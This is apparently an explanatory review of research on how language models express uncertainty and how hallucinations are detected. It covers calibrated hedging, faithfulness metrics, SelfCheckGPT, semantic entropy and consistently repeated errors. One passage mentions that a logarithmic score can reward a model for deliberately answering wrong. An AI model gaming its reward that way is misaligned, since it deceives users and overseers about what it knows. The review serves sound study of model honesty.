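Band and colleagues started from Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with known answers. They used another model to turn each question into a request for a paragraph. For example, a question asking in which book a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel became a request to write about that book. They kept the answer, *Treasure Island*, for scoring.

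Before any reinforcement learning, Llama needed some ability to express doubt in a paragraph. For each request, the researchers sampled several paragraphs from Llama and had a commercial model merge them into one, wording each claim according to how many of the samples contained it. If 90% of the samples name one band and 5% name another, the merged paragraph might give the first with 90% confidence and mention the second as an unlikely possibility. They then trained Llama to produce the merged paragraph directly from the request. In effect, this supervised stage teaches the model to express in one answer the disagreement that would otherwise appear only across several.

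In the second stage the model writes a paragraph and a simulated reader forecasts the answer to the original question from it. The simulated reader consists of two small trained models. One lists every answer that the paragraph offers, and the other gives each of these a probability. Both learned from forecasts by a large commercial model playing the part of the reader, because asking people to read every training paragraph would have cost far too much. The reward is

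reward = log(probability the reader gives to the true answer)

With natural logarithms, the model's reward is −0.11 if the reader puts 90% on the true answer, −0.69 if 50%, and −2.30 if 10%. Suppose the model's first candidate answer to some kind of question is right 60% of the time and its second 40%. A paragraph that leads the reader to a 60/40 split then gets an average reward of −0.67, compared with −0.98 for one that leads to 90/10. Two further terms keep the reader's probabilities summing to one and keep the model close to its first-stage version.

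Damani and colleagues showed that a logarithmic score can reward a model for deliberately answering wrong. This reward avoids that problem because it depends on the probability given to the true answer. A paragraph that never mentions the true answer therefore gets the worst score.

### What the training achieved

For comparison, Band and colleagues also trained the same model with a reward for paragraphs that contain the right answer, which does not encourage expressing doubt. On TriviaQA, they used both human readers and a commercial model as the reader. The model had not trained on SciQ, which contains school science questions, or BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions written by experts. The last row gives scores for the individual claims in biographies of 500 people, another task absent from the training.

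| Test | Right: accuracy reward | Right: reader reward | Calibration error: accuracy reward | Calibration error: supervised stage only | Calibration error: reader reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.108 |
| SciQ, simulated reader | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
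| BioASQ, simulated reader | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.389 | 0.342 |
| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.301 | 0.266 |

With the accuracy reward, the calibration error nearly equals the share of wrong answers in every row, which means the readers treated whatever the paragraph asserted as certain. Band and colleagues had told them to ignore what they already knew, so they had little else to rely on. That instruction is a fair way to isolate the effect of the text, but it makes the assertive paragraphs look as harmful as possible, because a reader with some doubts of their own would not be 100% confident in everything.

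Most of the improvement came from the supervised stage. With human readers, reinforcement learning then lowered the error from 0.163 to 0.116, though the margins of error overlap slightly. With the simulated reader, the gain from reinforcement learning is clear. The error was roughly two times as high on SciQ and three times as high on BioASQ as on TriviaQA, so calibration in prose transfers to new subjects about as imperfectly as calibration in stated numbers.

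Band and colleagues also gave readers the merged summaries themselves, each made from eight new paragraphs by the older Llama model. On TriviaQA, these summaries had a calibration error of 0.112, compared with 0.108 for the single paragraph from the fully trained model. On SciQ, the single paragraph had the lower error, 0.213 compared with 0.295. GPT-4, when simply asked to indicate its uncertainty with probabilities, got far more TriviaQA questions right (77.7%) but had a calibration error of 0.212.

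The biographies are the most like ordinary chatbot prose. When asked about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the trained model wrote that it was 75% confident he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and that it was uncertain whether he came from Ireland or Scotland, but he comes from South Africa. The hedge is a useful warning, though a reader who assumed that one of the two countries was correct would still be misled. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

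The example also shows the main limit of the result: many of the doubts in these texts are percentages, which a human or a program can easily read. The experiment shows that a paragraph can carry calibrated confidence for each claim, but it provides much less evidence about phrases like "I believe" or "probably". Band and colleagues leave ambiguous phrases to future work. To score such phrases in the biographies, they gave the scoring model a short list of probabilities that people in an older survey had attached to common expressions, and let it extrapolate.

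### Comparing the words with repeated answers

Later work on hedging has mostly aimed at a different standard, which Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) call faithful uncertainty. An answer meets this standard if its wording matches the model's own confidence, whether or not that confidence matches the facts. Their paper, *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, lists attempts to meet it by prompting, by further training and by altering a model's internal activity.

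Yona, Aharoni and Geva proposed a way in 2024 to measure how well an answer's wording matches the model's confidence. A language model acting as a judge picks out the assertions in an answer and scores how decisive each one sounds, from 0 to 1. The score represents the probability a reader would give the assertion from the wording alone. The researchers then ask the model that gave the answer the same question 20 more times, and take its confidence in an assertion to be the share of new answers that don't contradict that assertion.

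faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose 12 of 20 new answers give somebody's birthday as 3 July, so the confidence is 0.6. "His birthday is 3 July" has a decisiveness of about 1, which gives it a faithfulness of 0.6. "His birthday is probably 3 July" has a decisiveness of 0.7 and a faithfulness of 0.9. "It could conceivably be 3 July" has a decisiveness of 0.2 and a faithfulness of 0.6, because the measure penalises too much hedging as well as too little. Producing a hedged answer takes one run of the model, but checking whether the hedge is faithful takes 21 runs per question, plus the judge's runs.

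If these scores were simply averaged, a model with high confidence in nearly all its answers could score well just by sounding certain every time. Yona, Aharoni and Geva therefore sort the answers into ten bands of confidence and weight each band equally, so a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5.

The study tested two GPT models and three Gemini models on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling the models to hedge when uncertain raised Gemini Ultra's score on PopQA to 0.70, the best result in the study, but adding worked examples to that instruction lowered it to 0.53. The models did hedge when asked, but they often hedged answers they would have repeated if asked again and failed to hedge answers they would have changed.

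In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 16 models and 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets, which covered mathematics, science and common sense as well as trivia. The models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without special instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions for each dataset. The best instruction varied from model to model, and larger models did only slightly better. Twelve kinds of more elaborate prompt, including examples, promised rewards and step-by-step directions, added at most about 0.08 to a model's average.

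A rise in score from 0.5 to 0.6 may mean only that a model hedges more, without placing its hedges any better. The 0.5 baseline is right for a model that always sounds certain, but a model that worded every answer as a coin toss would be off by only about 25 points on average and score about 0.75. That is higher than any model in either study scored under the instructions described so far, though such wording would give a reader no information. Liu, Yona and colleagues also compared average decisiveness with average confidence across datasets and prompts, and found no statistically significant correlation for 14 of their 16 models. This is stronger evidence of poor hedging than the headline scores are.

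The judge is another source of error. Liu, Yona and colleagues compared its decisiveness ratings with human ratings and found a correlation of about 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts. With the scoring instructions from the 2024 study, the correlation for short answers was only 0.21, so the older results depend on a rather imprecise measure of how decisive the answers sounded.

MetaFaith proposes a method of the same name for generating instructions that tell a model to reflect on how sure it is before it words its answer. The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals. The paper reports that it improved faithfulness by up to 61% and that people preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. The abstract describes the rival answers as the original ones, but the introduction describes them as produced by a simple instruction to express uncertainty. If the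 introduction is right, the result would show that people prefer better hedging to worse, which is a weaker finding than a preference for hedges over plain assertion.

The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well hedge better. Yona, Geva and Matias cite two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, expressed their confidence better than other models. They add that reasoning models hallucinate more.

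### Faithful to the model or to the facts?

A model that gives the birthday as 3 July all 20 times, without hedging, gets a perfect faithfulness score even if the date is wrong. By design, the score does not detect consistent errors. Yona, Geva and Matias accept this limitation and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only improving the model's knowledge can fix.

They defend the standard by showing how many right answers are lost if a model declines doubtful questions instead. Suppose a model gets 25% of its answers wrong, its confidence is well calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.71, a typical figure for factual questions. In their simulation, reducing the error rate to 5% this way discards 52% of the right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it becomes negligible only at about 0.95, which they say no current method reaches on questions that depend on knowledge.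 Hedging keeps all the right answers. It also requires less of the model, which only has to detect that its confidence is, say, 0.6 and choose a phrase to match, whether or not 60% of such answers are correct.

That last step is the weakest part of the argument because it leaves the reader to judge whether the answer is right. A faithful hedge helps with this only to the extent that agreement among the model's answers tracks accuracy. If answers with 60% agreement are right 40% of the time, "probably" is faithful but misleading. Yona, Geva and Matias also redefine hallucinations as confident errors, so an error with a suitable hedge no longer counts as one. Under the ordinary definition it is still a hallucination, and the reader still has to work out which hedged answers are wrong.

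In practice, too, a method that improves the accuracy of stated confidence needn't improve its faithfulness. Liu, Yona and colleagues tried a prompt designed to improve factual calibration, in which the model states relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. Faithfulness scores fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. The direction of this change is clear enough to support the point, but its size is hard to interpret. The lowest possible score is about 0.25 if answers fall in every band of confidence, so scores this low suggest that some bands were empty.

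Faithful hedging is hard to teach by example because the right hedge depends on which facts the model has learned, and training changes that. Examples can therefore train the model to express doubt about facts it has since learned, or to confidently state facts it hasn't learned. A model may also pick up a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question names somebody obscure, which would look like self-knowledge in most tests. Yona, Geva and Matias raise both problems and regard them as unsolved.

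### Does a hedging phrase keep its meaning?

People could still learn to read a model's hedges if it used them consistently. "Fairly certain" could mean 60% in one model's answers and 90% in another's, as long as each model kept to its own usage. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with seven models and seven datasets, on subjects including law, medicine, school mathematics and common sense. They had the models add a phrase expressing confidence to each answer. They then measured how often the answers containing each phrase were right on one set of questions, and used that figure to predict the phrase's accuracy on other sets.

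This worked fairly well within a dataset, where the predictions had an average calibration error of 8 percentage points. Applying the same figures to a different dataset raised the error to 18 points. The models' stated percentages had an average error of 17 points. The comparison within a dataset favors the phrases, because their values were fitted on questions with known answers and the percentages were left unadjusted. Even so, GPT-4o's raw percentages had a slightly lower error (7.6 points) than its fitted phrases (8.6 points).

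A weaker requirement is that phrases keep the same order across datasets, so that answers marked "almost certain" are always right more often than those marked "fairly certain". The models mostly failed to meet it. On a scale where 1 means the same order of phrases in every dataset and 0 means no relation, the models averaged 0.21, and the best of them, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 0.37. The average barely changed when Liu, Zong and colleagues counted only phrases that a model had used at least 100 times, so rare phrases don't explain the low scores.

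Answers containing a given phrase were less accurate on harder datasets. Their accuracy had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy. Models seem to keep the same tone as questions get harder and their accuracy falls, so their wording doesn't warn readers that errors have become more likely.

Liu, Zong and colleagues also complain that the models hardly ever used a phrase to mean "almost certainly wrong". A reasonably common phrase had an accuracy below 10% in only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset. This criticism is weak because six of the seven datasets consist of yes/no or multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess is right at least a fifth of the time. On those datasets, a phrase with an accuracy below 10% would have to mark answers that were worse than guesses.

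More accurate models used their phrases more consistently, with a correlation of −0.88 between a model's accuracy and the instability of its phrases across datasets. With only seven models, this is suggestive at most, but it gives some reason to expect later models to hedge more consistently. For now, someone who has learned how often a chatbot is right when it says "probably" about geography can't assume the same rate for tax law.

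### What readers do with a hedge

A hedge has no effect if the reader skips it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, and calls the difference the calibration gap. If a model assigns an answer a 60% chance of being correct and people who read its explanation assign it 85%, the gap is 25 points. A second measure, the discrimination gap, compares how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

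People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. According to UC Irvine (2025), changing the explanations can help people judge uncertainty and tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of readers' misplaced trust therefore comes from the wording, which usually leaves out the model's own indications that an answer may be wrong.

The human readers in Band and colleagues' experiment also responded to expressed doubt. Their calibration error fell from 0.404 to 0.116 when the paragraphs contained it, with no loss of accuracy. However, unlike someone skimming a chatbot's reply, they had been told to rely on the text and answered a question about it straight after reading it. Much of the doubt was expressed as percentages, but Yona, Aharoni and Geva cite a 2024 user study by Kim and colleagues which suggests that doubt expressed in ordinary language can also reduce overreliance when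 people are looking for information.

The usual objection to hedged answers is that people prefer decisive ones, and that a chatbot that hedges constantly will seem incompetent and slow them down. Yona, Geva and Matias reply that hedges can be local. Flagging one date in a biography, or one line in a program, is a very small burden on the reader and leaves the rest of the answer alone. They exclude creative writing, where nobody needs the warning. This is a sensible argument about design, but they offer no measurements to support it. The objection is also about what people like, and someone who dislikes a hedge may still check the answer because of it.

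Whether hedges are worth the annoyance depends largely on how selectively the model uses them. Suppose 250 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If the model hedges 300 answers and 150 of those are wrong, a hedged answer has a 50% chance of being wrong and an unhedged one about 14%, so the hedged ones are worth checking. If it hedges 900 answers, including 240 of the wrong ones, a hedged answer has a 27% chance of being wrong, barely more than the 25% for all answers, so a reader would lose very little by ignoring the hedges.

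## How does disagreement among answers become a warning?

Scoring the disagreement among several answers is easy when they are numbers or dates. It is harder when they are sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing and share almost no words, and harder still when they are paragraphs that each make many claims.

### Counting matching answers

The simplest score is self-consistency, the share of the sampled answers that match the most common one.

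Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the procedure to improve accuracy. They had a model reason through each problem 40 times, ignored the reasoning, and kept the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%.

Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to different correct lines of reasoning ending at the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to end at different wrong answers. Agreement can therefore serve as a confidence score, as long as the mistakes don't lead to the same wrong answer. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the text, adjusted for length. This gave 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally, because the model gave nearly all of its solutions similar probabilities, whether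 right or wrong.

Self-consistency works only when a program can match answers exactly, and it ignores how the remaining answers are split. If six of ten answers agree, the score is 60% whether the other four are all the same or all different. The score also describes the most common answer, which may not be the one the reader saw. If the ten answers are 3 July six times, 15 June three times and 1 January once, a reader shown 1 January has an answer with only 10% support.

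### Checking a passage against other passages

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) applied the same idea to whole passages. They had OpenAI's GPT-3 write a passage about a person at temperature 0, then sampled 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. Facts the model has learned should recur in the new passages, while invented details should vary. They then scored each sentence of the first passage by how badly it fit the other 20.

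They tried five ways to compute that score and tested them on 238 passages. Annotators had marked 40% of the 1,908 sentences in these passages as entirely wrong, 33% as partly wrong and 27% as accurate. The results below are areas under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the threshold loosens. The harder test counts only entirely wrong sentences as errors and leaves out entirely invented passages.

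| Method | How it scores a sentence | Any error | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | – | 73.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (best version for each test) | Improbable words in the sentence | 87.5 | 38.9 |
| Similarity | Distance from the closest sentence in each new passage | 82.0 | 46.0 |
| Questions | Share of quiz answers that change when a program answers from the new passages | 84.3 | 40.1 |
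| Word counts | How rare the sentence's rarest word is across all passages | 85.6 | 41.0 |
| Contradiction | Average probability that a new passage contradicts the sentence | 92.5 | 45.2 |
| Prompt | Share of new passages that do not support the sentence, according to ChatGPT | 93.4 | 53.2 |

The word-count version takes the least compute and does surprisingly well, but it treats synonyms as different words. A later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, addresses this by pooling the counts of words with very similar meanings. The contradiction version uses a small model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. To compute its score, this version drops the "neither" option and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to one. The prompt version assigns 0 to each passage that supports the sentence, 1 to each that doesn't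 and 0.5 to an unclear reply, then averages these values, so a sentence without support in 14 of 20 passages scores 0.7.

The scores for detecting any error are misleadingly high because 73% of the sentences contained one, so flagging sentences at random would do nearly as well as some of the methods. The harder test, finding the bad sentences in a partly correct passage, is closer to what a reader needs. The prompt version still did best on that test, but many of its flags were wrong. Manakul and colleagues also replaced the sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The prompt version then scored 93.6 for any error, almost the same as before, but its score on the harder test rose to 65.3. Sampled passages were therefore nearly as useful as a reference text for detecting any error, but clearly worse for finding the worst sentences in a mixed passage.

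One likely reason is that passages differ in what they mention as well as in what they claim. If most of the new passages leave out a woman's school, the prompt version will score a true sentence about it as doubtful because they don't support it. A sentence can also contain one true claim and one false one, which a single score can't separate. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge this second problem and suggest splitting sentences into separate facts.

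### Why a change of phrasing looks like doubt

For a single question, a more principled score uses entropy, which measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

entropy = −Σ p × log p

Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Entropy calculated from the probability of each text a language model might write measures doubt about wording together with doubt about facts, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty*.

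Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats, which fairly reflects the model's uncertainty. Now suppose the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome". The three probabilities are the same, so the entropy is still 0.94, although the model now gives Paris a probability of 0.9. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers before computing the entropy gives 0.33.

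Full sentences make the problem worse because there are many ways to phrase them. Longer texts also have lower probabilities, which raises the measured entropy even when the extra words carry no information.

### Computing semantic entropy

Semantic entropy is the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of a model's answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Nature* the following year. To compute it, one first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten.

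The next step groups answers that mean the same thing. The method treats two answers as having the same meaning when each entails the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" entail each other, so they go in one group. "He was born on 3 July" entails "He was born in July", but not the reverse, so they go in separate groups. The program tests each answer together with the question, because "Paris" alone isn't a statement and so entails nothing.

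The first answer starts a group. The program compares each later answer with one member of each existing group, adds it to the first group that matches, and starts a new group if none does. For ten answers, this takes at most 45 comparisons, each made in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language-inference model to make the comparisons. They checked 300 answers by hand and found that the model's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a supplied text. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of people.

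The program then adds up the probabilities of the texts in each group and computes the entropy over the groups:

p(meaning) = Σ p(text), over the sampled texts with that meaning

semantic entropy = −Σ p(meaning) × log p(meaning)

The sampled texts are only a few of those the model could have written, so the group probabilities must be rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the model produces "3 July" with probability 0.3, "July 3rd" with 0.2 and "15 June" with 0.1. The first two form a group with probability 0.5, and the third forms its own group with 0.1. After rescaling, these become 0.83 and 0.17, and the semantic entropy is 0.45 nats.

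In practice, Farquhar and colleagues replace each answer's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, because long answers would otherwise get almost no weight. They admit that this has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues found that it made no difference for short trivia answers.

When a service returns only text, a simpler version uses the share of answers in each group as its probability. If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is

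−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats

The entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10 (about 2.30), when all ten differ. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides the entropy by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1. The 6–3–1 split scores 0.39.

Unlike self-consistency, entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed. A 6–4 split and a 6–1–1–1–1 split both have a self-consistency of 60%, but their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23 nats. However, entropy is calculated over all the answers to a question, so each of them gets the same score. In the 6–3–1 split, the single answer of 1 January gets the same 0.90 as 3 July, despite having far less support.

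*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors, lists semantic entropy among the methods that need token probabilities, and SelfCheckGPT and stated confidence among those that need only text. This is correct for the original version of semantic entropy, but the count version needs only text, so anyone who can send a question ten times can use it. Its weakness is that a small sample of answers can miss some meanings. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) accounts for unseen meanings statistically, which reduces the number of answers needed.

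Kuhn and colleagues first tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, ten answers contained 3.9 different meanings on average when the model got the question wrong and 1.9 when it got it right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy raised it only to 0.83. On CoQA, where the model answers questions about a supplied text and rarely gives more than two meanings, semantic entropy raised the AUROC more, from 0.66 to 0.77.

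They also found that raising the temperature makes the answers more varied, which exposes more of the alternatives, but also makes each answer less accurate. A temperature of 0.5 worked best for them. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled at a temperature of 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference.

### The *Nature* study

The study by Farquhar and colleagues made semantic entropy a standard method for detecting hallucinations. The researchers tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct and one of Mistral Instruct. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, the life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. Some of the datasets include passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because models given the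 passages made too few mistakes to study.

Each model answered in a single sentence. GPT-4 marked the model's best answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer, and the researchers checked a sample of these marks by hand. They measured how well semantic entropy and three other scores predicted the errors, and averaged the results over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | What it uses | AUROC |
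|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten answers, grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| The model's own verdict | The probability that the model calls its best answer true, after seeing its other answers and some marked examples | 0.698 |
| Ordinary entropy | Ten answers, not grouped | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | The model's internal activity, with 400 marked questions for training | 0.687 |

The comparison with ordinary entropy is the most informative because the two scores differ mainly in whether they group the answers by meaning. Grouping raised the AUROC by 0.10, and the average was between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. The count version did about as well as the version with token probabilities. Still, an AUROC of 0.79 means that the wrong answer looks more certain in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's own verdict improved with model size, and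 the paper notes that it might become more competitive in very capable models.

Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only confabulations, but their test counts every wrong answer, including errors the model makes consistently, which the method cannot catch. They therefore describe the results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, which seems fair.

They also conclude that confabulations must be a major share of all errors, since the trained classifier can in principle detect other kinds of error and still did worse. This conclusion is weaker, because the classifier was simple and trained on only 400 examples, so it could have done worse for reasons unrelated to the kinds of error the models made.

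### Splitting a long answer into claims

This procedure doesn't work directly on a whole paragraph, because two biographies of the same person may agree on some facts and disagree on others. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't work either. Given the same opening, a model might write about the person's family one time and their profession the next, and the procedure would treat the two sentences as having different meanings even if the model was confident in both facts.

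Farquhar and colleagues solve this by turning each claim into questions. A language model first splits the paragraph into factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim would answer. It avoids yes-or-no questions and questions that give the answer away. The original model then answers each question three times in as few words as possible. The program adds the original claim to these three answers, computes the semantic entropy of the four, and averages the result over the six questions.

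Suppose a biography claims a woman studied chemistry at Leeds. One question might be "Which university did she attend?" If the new answers are Leeds, Leeds and Durham, the four answers, including the original, split 3–1 and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Another might be "What subject did she study?" If all three new answers are chemistry, the entropy is 0. The claim's average score over these two questions would be 0.28, and a claim the model invented should score much higher.

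The researchers tested this on biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so the researchers used the count version. They also had to relax the grouping rule, so that two answers counted as the same if one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. GPT-4 often refused to answer the questions. When more than half of the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown" or "unclear", the researchers set the entropy to its maximum.

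Semantic entropy ranked the claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, with or without first showing it the new answers. Asking GPT-4 after showing it the new answers was slightly more accurate once the most doubtful 20% of claims were removed. With only 45 false claims, small differences like this one are uncertain.

The main source of errors was the questions, which sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. Averaging across questions can also hide a false detail. If only one of the six questions asks about that detail, and all four answers to it differ, the question has an entropy of 1.39 but adds only 0.23 to the claim's score. A claim with one wrong year among several well-known facts could therefore look quite safe. The procedure also requires 18 new answers for every claim, which is a lot of computation.

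### Rephrasing the question as well as resampling

All of these methods repeat the same prompt, so an answer that depends on how the question is worded may look more certain than it is. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*. They have a language model write three paraphrases of each question and sample eight answers to each. They discard paraphrases that differ too much or too little from the original, then group all 24 answers and compute the entropy as before.

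They also changed the grouping. Their version first merges identical answers, then answers with very similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), and then answers that pass an entailment test. Finally, it revisits borderline pairs and splits or merges groups if that makes the whole arrangement more coherent. They tested every combination on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, with TriviaQA questions and with SQuAD questions that either included the relevant passage or left it out. Averaging their six results gives these AUROCs:

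| | Ordinary grouping | Improved grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Original question only | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement therefore came from better grouping. With ordinary grouping, paraphrasing helped in three of the six cases and hurt in the other three. With improved grouping, it helped noticeably in only two, both with Qwen. Tong and colleagues describe the gains from paraphrasing as modest. One possible explanation is that paraphrased questions produce answers with more varied wording, which a crude grouping method treats as different meanings.

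A paraphrase can also remove disagreement. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tests whether ambiguous questions can be spotted by changing their wording slightly and measuring how much the answers vary. When a language model paraphrased the questions, the measured uncertainty was lower than with no rewording, and the AUROC was 0.637, compared with 0.708 for mechanical changes. This is probably because a model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, and so settles on one reading. The experiment shows that a paraphrase can change the question being answered, but it was about ambiguity, so it doesn't show that paraphrasing hides hallucinations.

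### Treating similarity as a matter of degree

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers, and mistakes in either direction distort the entropy. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model names the third planet from the sun six times. Three answers are Earth, two are Saturn and one is Mars, so there should be three groups, but the two-way entailment test produces five. It separates "I think it could be Earth" from "It is Earth". It also separates "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" from "The answer is Saturn", because the shorter answer doesn't mention Earth and so doesn't entail the longer one. The two extra groups raise the semantic entropy from 1.01 nats to 1.56.

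Their alternative groups answers by the similarity of their embeddings, then multiplies each group's share by the average similarity of its members before computing the entropy. The multiplication can't matter much, since the answers in a group are already about 95% similar, so any improvement must come mainly from the grouping. (For a group with less than about 37% of the answers, a lower similarity even reduces the index, which is the opposite of what the paper intends.)

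For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, Abdaljalil and colleagues' detector, which compares answers by embedding similarity, had an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.763 for semantic entropy. However, they also used embedding similarity to decide which answers were right. This may favour their detector, because any quirk in the embeddings could affect both its score and the marking.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested a version that doesn't use groups. It uses Von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics. The method rescales a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers and computes its eigenvalues, a set of numbers that sum to one and replace the group probabilities. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Identical answers give an entropy of 0, and unrelated ones give 0.69. A similarity of 0.9 gives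 0.20, whereas a grouping rule with a cutoff of 0.85 would put the two answers together and give 0.

Pawar and colleagues, who work at the bank BNY, compared the two approaches on seven small datasets of 30 to 200 examples. They formed the groups for ordinary semantic entropy with embeddings, not entailment. With GPT-5.4, the ordinary version's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, and the graded version's from 0.54 to 0.77. The largest difference was on reading handwritten cheques, where the ordinary version scored exactly 0.500 and the graded version 0.774. A score of exactly 0.500 results when every question gets the same entropy, so the grouping had probably merged all the answers to each question. Two amounts that differ by one digit have very similar embeddings, even though they are different answers for a bank. The graded version's higher score shows that the answers did differ in informative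 ways.

The advantage wasn't general. On two of the seven datasets, the graded version was less than 0.01 better or no better, and its AUROC on financial summaries was 0.750 with GPT-5.4 but 0.468 with an older model, GPT-4.1 mini. The low scores for ordinary semantic entropy can't be compared directly with the 0.79 in *Nature*, because the models, questions and grouping rule all differed.

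## Which errors does repeated sampling miss, and which right answers does it flag?

Disagreement among a model's answers shows how widely its probability is spread over different meanings, not whether the answers are true. Repeated sampling can therefore miss a misconception the model has learned, because all ten samples may repeat it, giving a semantic entropy of zero. It can also flag right answers when a question has several. If there are ten, ten samples may give a different one each time, and the entropy is then as high as it can be for ten samples.

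### How common are repeated errors?

Agreement among a model's answers can be a poor indicator that they are correct. According to *Semantic Energy* (2025), in some datasets nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong.

Tan and colleagues counted consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and school science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. The sampling temperature of 0.5 probably inflated the counts of consistent errors, since some would have varied at a temperature of 1.

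They then tested detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In one version of the test every wrong answer was a consistent error, and in the other none was. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models and two datasets:

| Method | Consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Probability that the model calls its own answer true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
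| Classifier on internal activity, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Classifier on internal activity, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy fails on these errors almost by definition. Each wrong answer had already kept the same meaning across fifteen samples, so the ten samples used to compute the entropy score would nearly always agree too. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so they can score as less certain than the errors, which pushes the AUROC below 0.5. The other methods' drop in performance is more informative because none of them compares samples.

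In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured how often models are confidently wrong about things they know. They counted a model as knowing an answer if it gave that answer consistently across one sample at temperature 0 and five at 0.5. They then added a short preamble to each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the questions the model now got wrong. They tested Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each with and without instruction tuning (training to follow requests), and Gemma 2 27B.

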